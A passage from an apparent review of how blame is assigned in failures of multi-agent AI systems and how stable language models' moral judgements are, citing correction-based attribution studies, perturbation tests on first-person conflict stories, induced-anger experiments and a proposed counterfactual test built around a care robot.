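Corrections can also use information that the agent lacked. Zhang and colleagues give their analysing model the right answer, and *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the correction using an oracle that knows the ideal action at every step. An agent that trusted a normally reliable database may therefore have made the decisive error without being careless. Blame is easier to justify when the correction is to read a document the agent could have opened but skipped, as with the lazy doctor. Canale and Soulis found that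 corrections that made the agent read something had an average causal repair of 41.1 points.

An agent may be at fault without having made a decisive error. If two agents each make a mistake that would be enough to ruin the result, the failure is overdetermined. Correcting only one of the mistakes would not prevent it, so neither step passes the test. *ReplayRCA* includes 62 failures, 5 of which no model repaired. Those 5 may be overdetermined, or all the models may have missed a correction that would have worked.

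The definition also applies regardless of whether the task's goal is ethical. If a team sets out to defraud a customer and one agent refuses to send the false invoice, the refusal counts as the decisive error, because reversing it would have made the fraud succeed. A program that assigns moral blame would have to check whether somebody was harmed instead of whether the task failed, and then consider what the agent knew, intended and could reasonably have done.

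### Blame in written cases

Researchers can use written cases to ask about blame directly. In 2023, a project called MoCa compared language models with people on causal and moral judgements; *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) lists it among related work. More recent studies examine how stable the models' judgements are.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on first-person accounts of conflicts. Researchers ask a model whether the narrator, the other party, everybody or nobody is at fault, then alter the text and ask again.

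| Original verdict | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nobody is at fault | 54.0% |
| Everybody is at fault | 50.6% |
| The narrator is at fault | 29.8% |
| The other party is at fault | 8.9% |

Verdicts that single out one party were much more stable than verdicts of shared blame or no blame. This may be because the other cases were less clear-cut. But harms that involve several agents often call for a verdict of shared blame or no blame, so the instability would matter there.

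Some of the alterations added persuasive language. Models blamed narrators more when the narrators criticised themselves, and tended to do the same when they tried to justify themselves. Blaming a self-critical narrator more can be reasonable if they admit to having behaved this way many times, because that is evidence about their character, but the verdict should stay the same if they only express more guilt about the same act.

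Anger can also affect how language models assign blame. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers induced anger in models before asking them to rate blame and punishment in short negligence cases. Models that reasoned before answering tended to become harsher, as angry people do. With this reasoning turned off, the effect was weaker or absent in some models and reversed in others. The anger had nothing to do with the cases, so the models that became harsher showed the same bias as people.

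These results show that irrelevant changes can affect a model's verdict. They provide less evidence about whether relevant changes affect it in the right way. One could test this by changing a single fact in a case and comparing the new verdict with what each definition implies. The table does this for the care robot, starting from a night when a nurse was free but the robot did not know it.

| Change to the story | Delta | Beckers's causal account | Strict strategic reading |
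|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Every nurse was busy, but the robot did not know | 0.07 | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| The robot knew that a nurse was free | 0.1 | Responsible | Responsible |
| The robot could have blocked the patient's way | 0.1 | Responsible | Responsible |
| The report of the fall includes an apology | 0.07 | Responsible | Not responsible |

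The second row separates delta from the causal account. The third and fourth test whether a model's verdict responds to changes in knowledge and in the available alternatives, and the last row is a control. A model that changed its verdict as often in the last row as in the others would probably be responding to the wording instead of the counterfactuals. The test would need many new stories, because the training data may include well-known cases such as the trolley problem, along with philosophers' verdicts on them.
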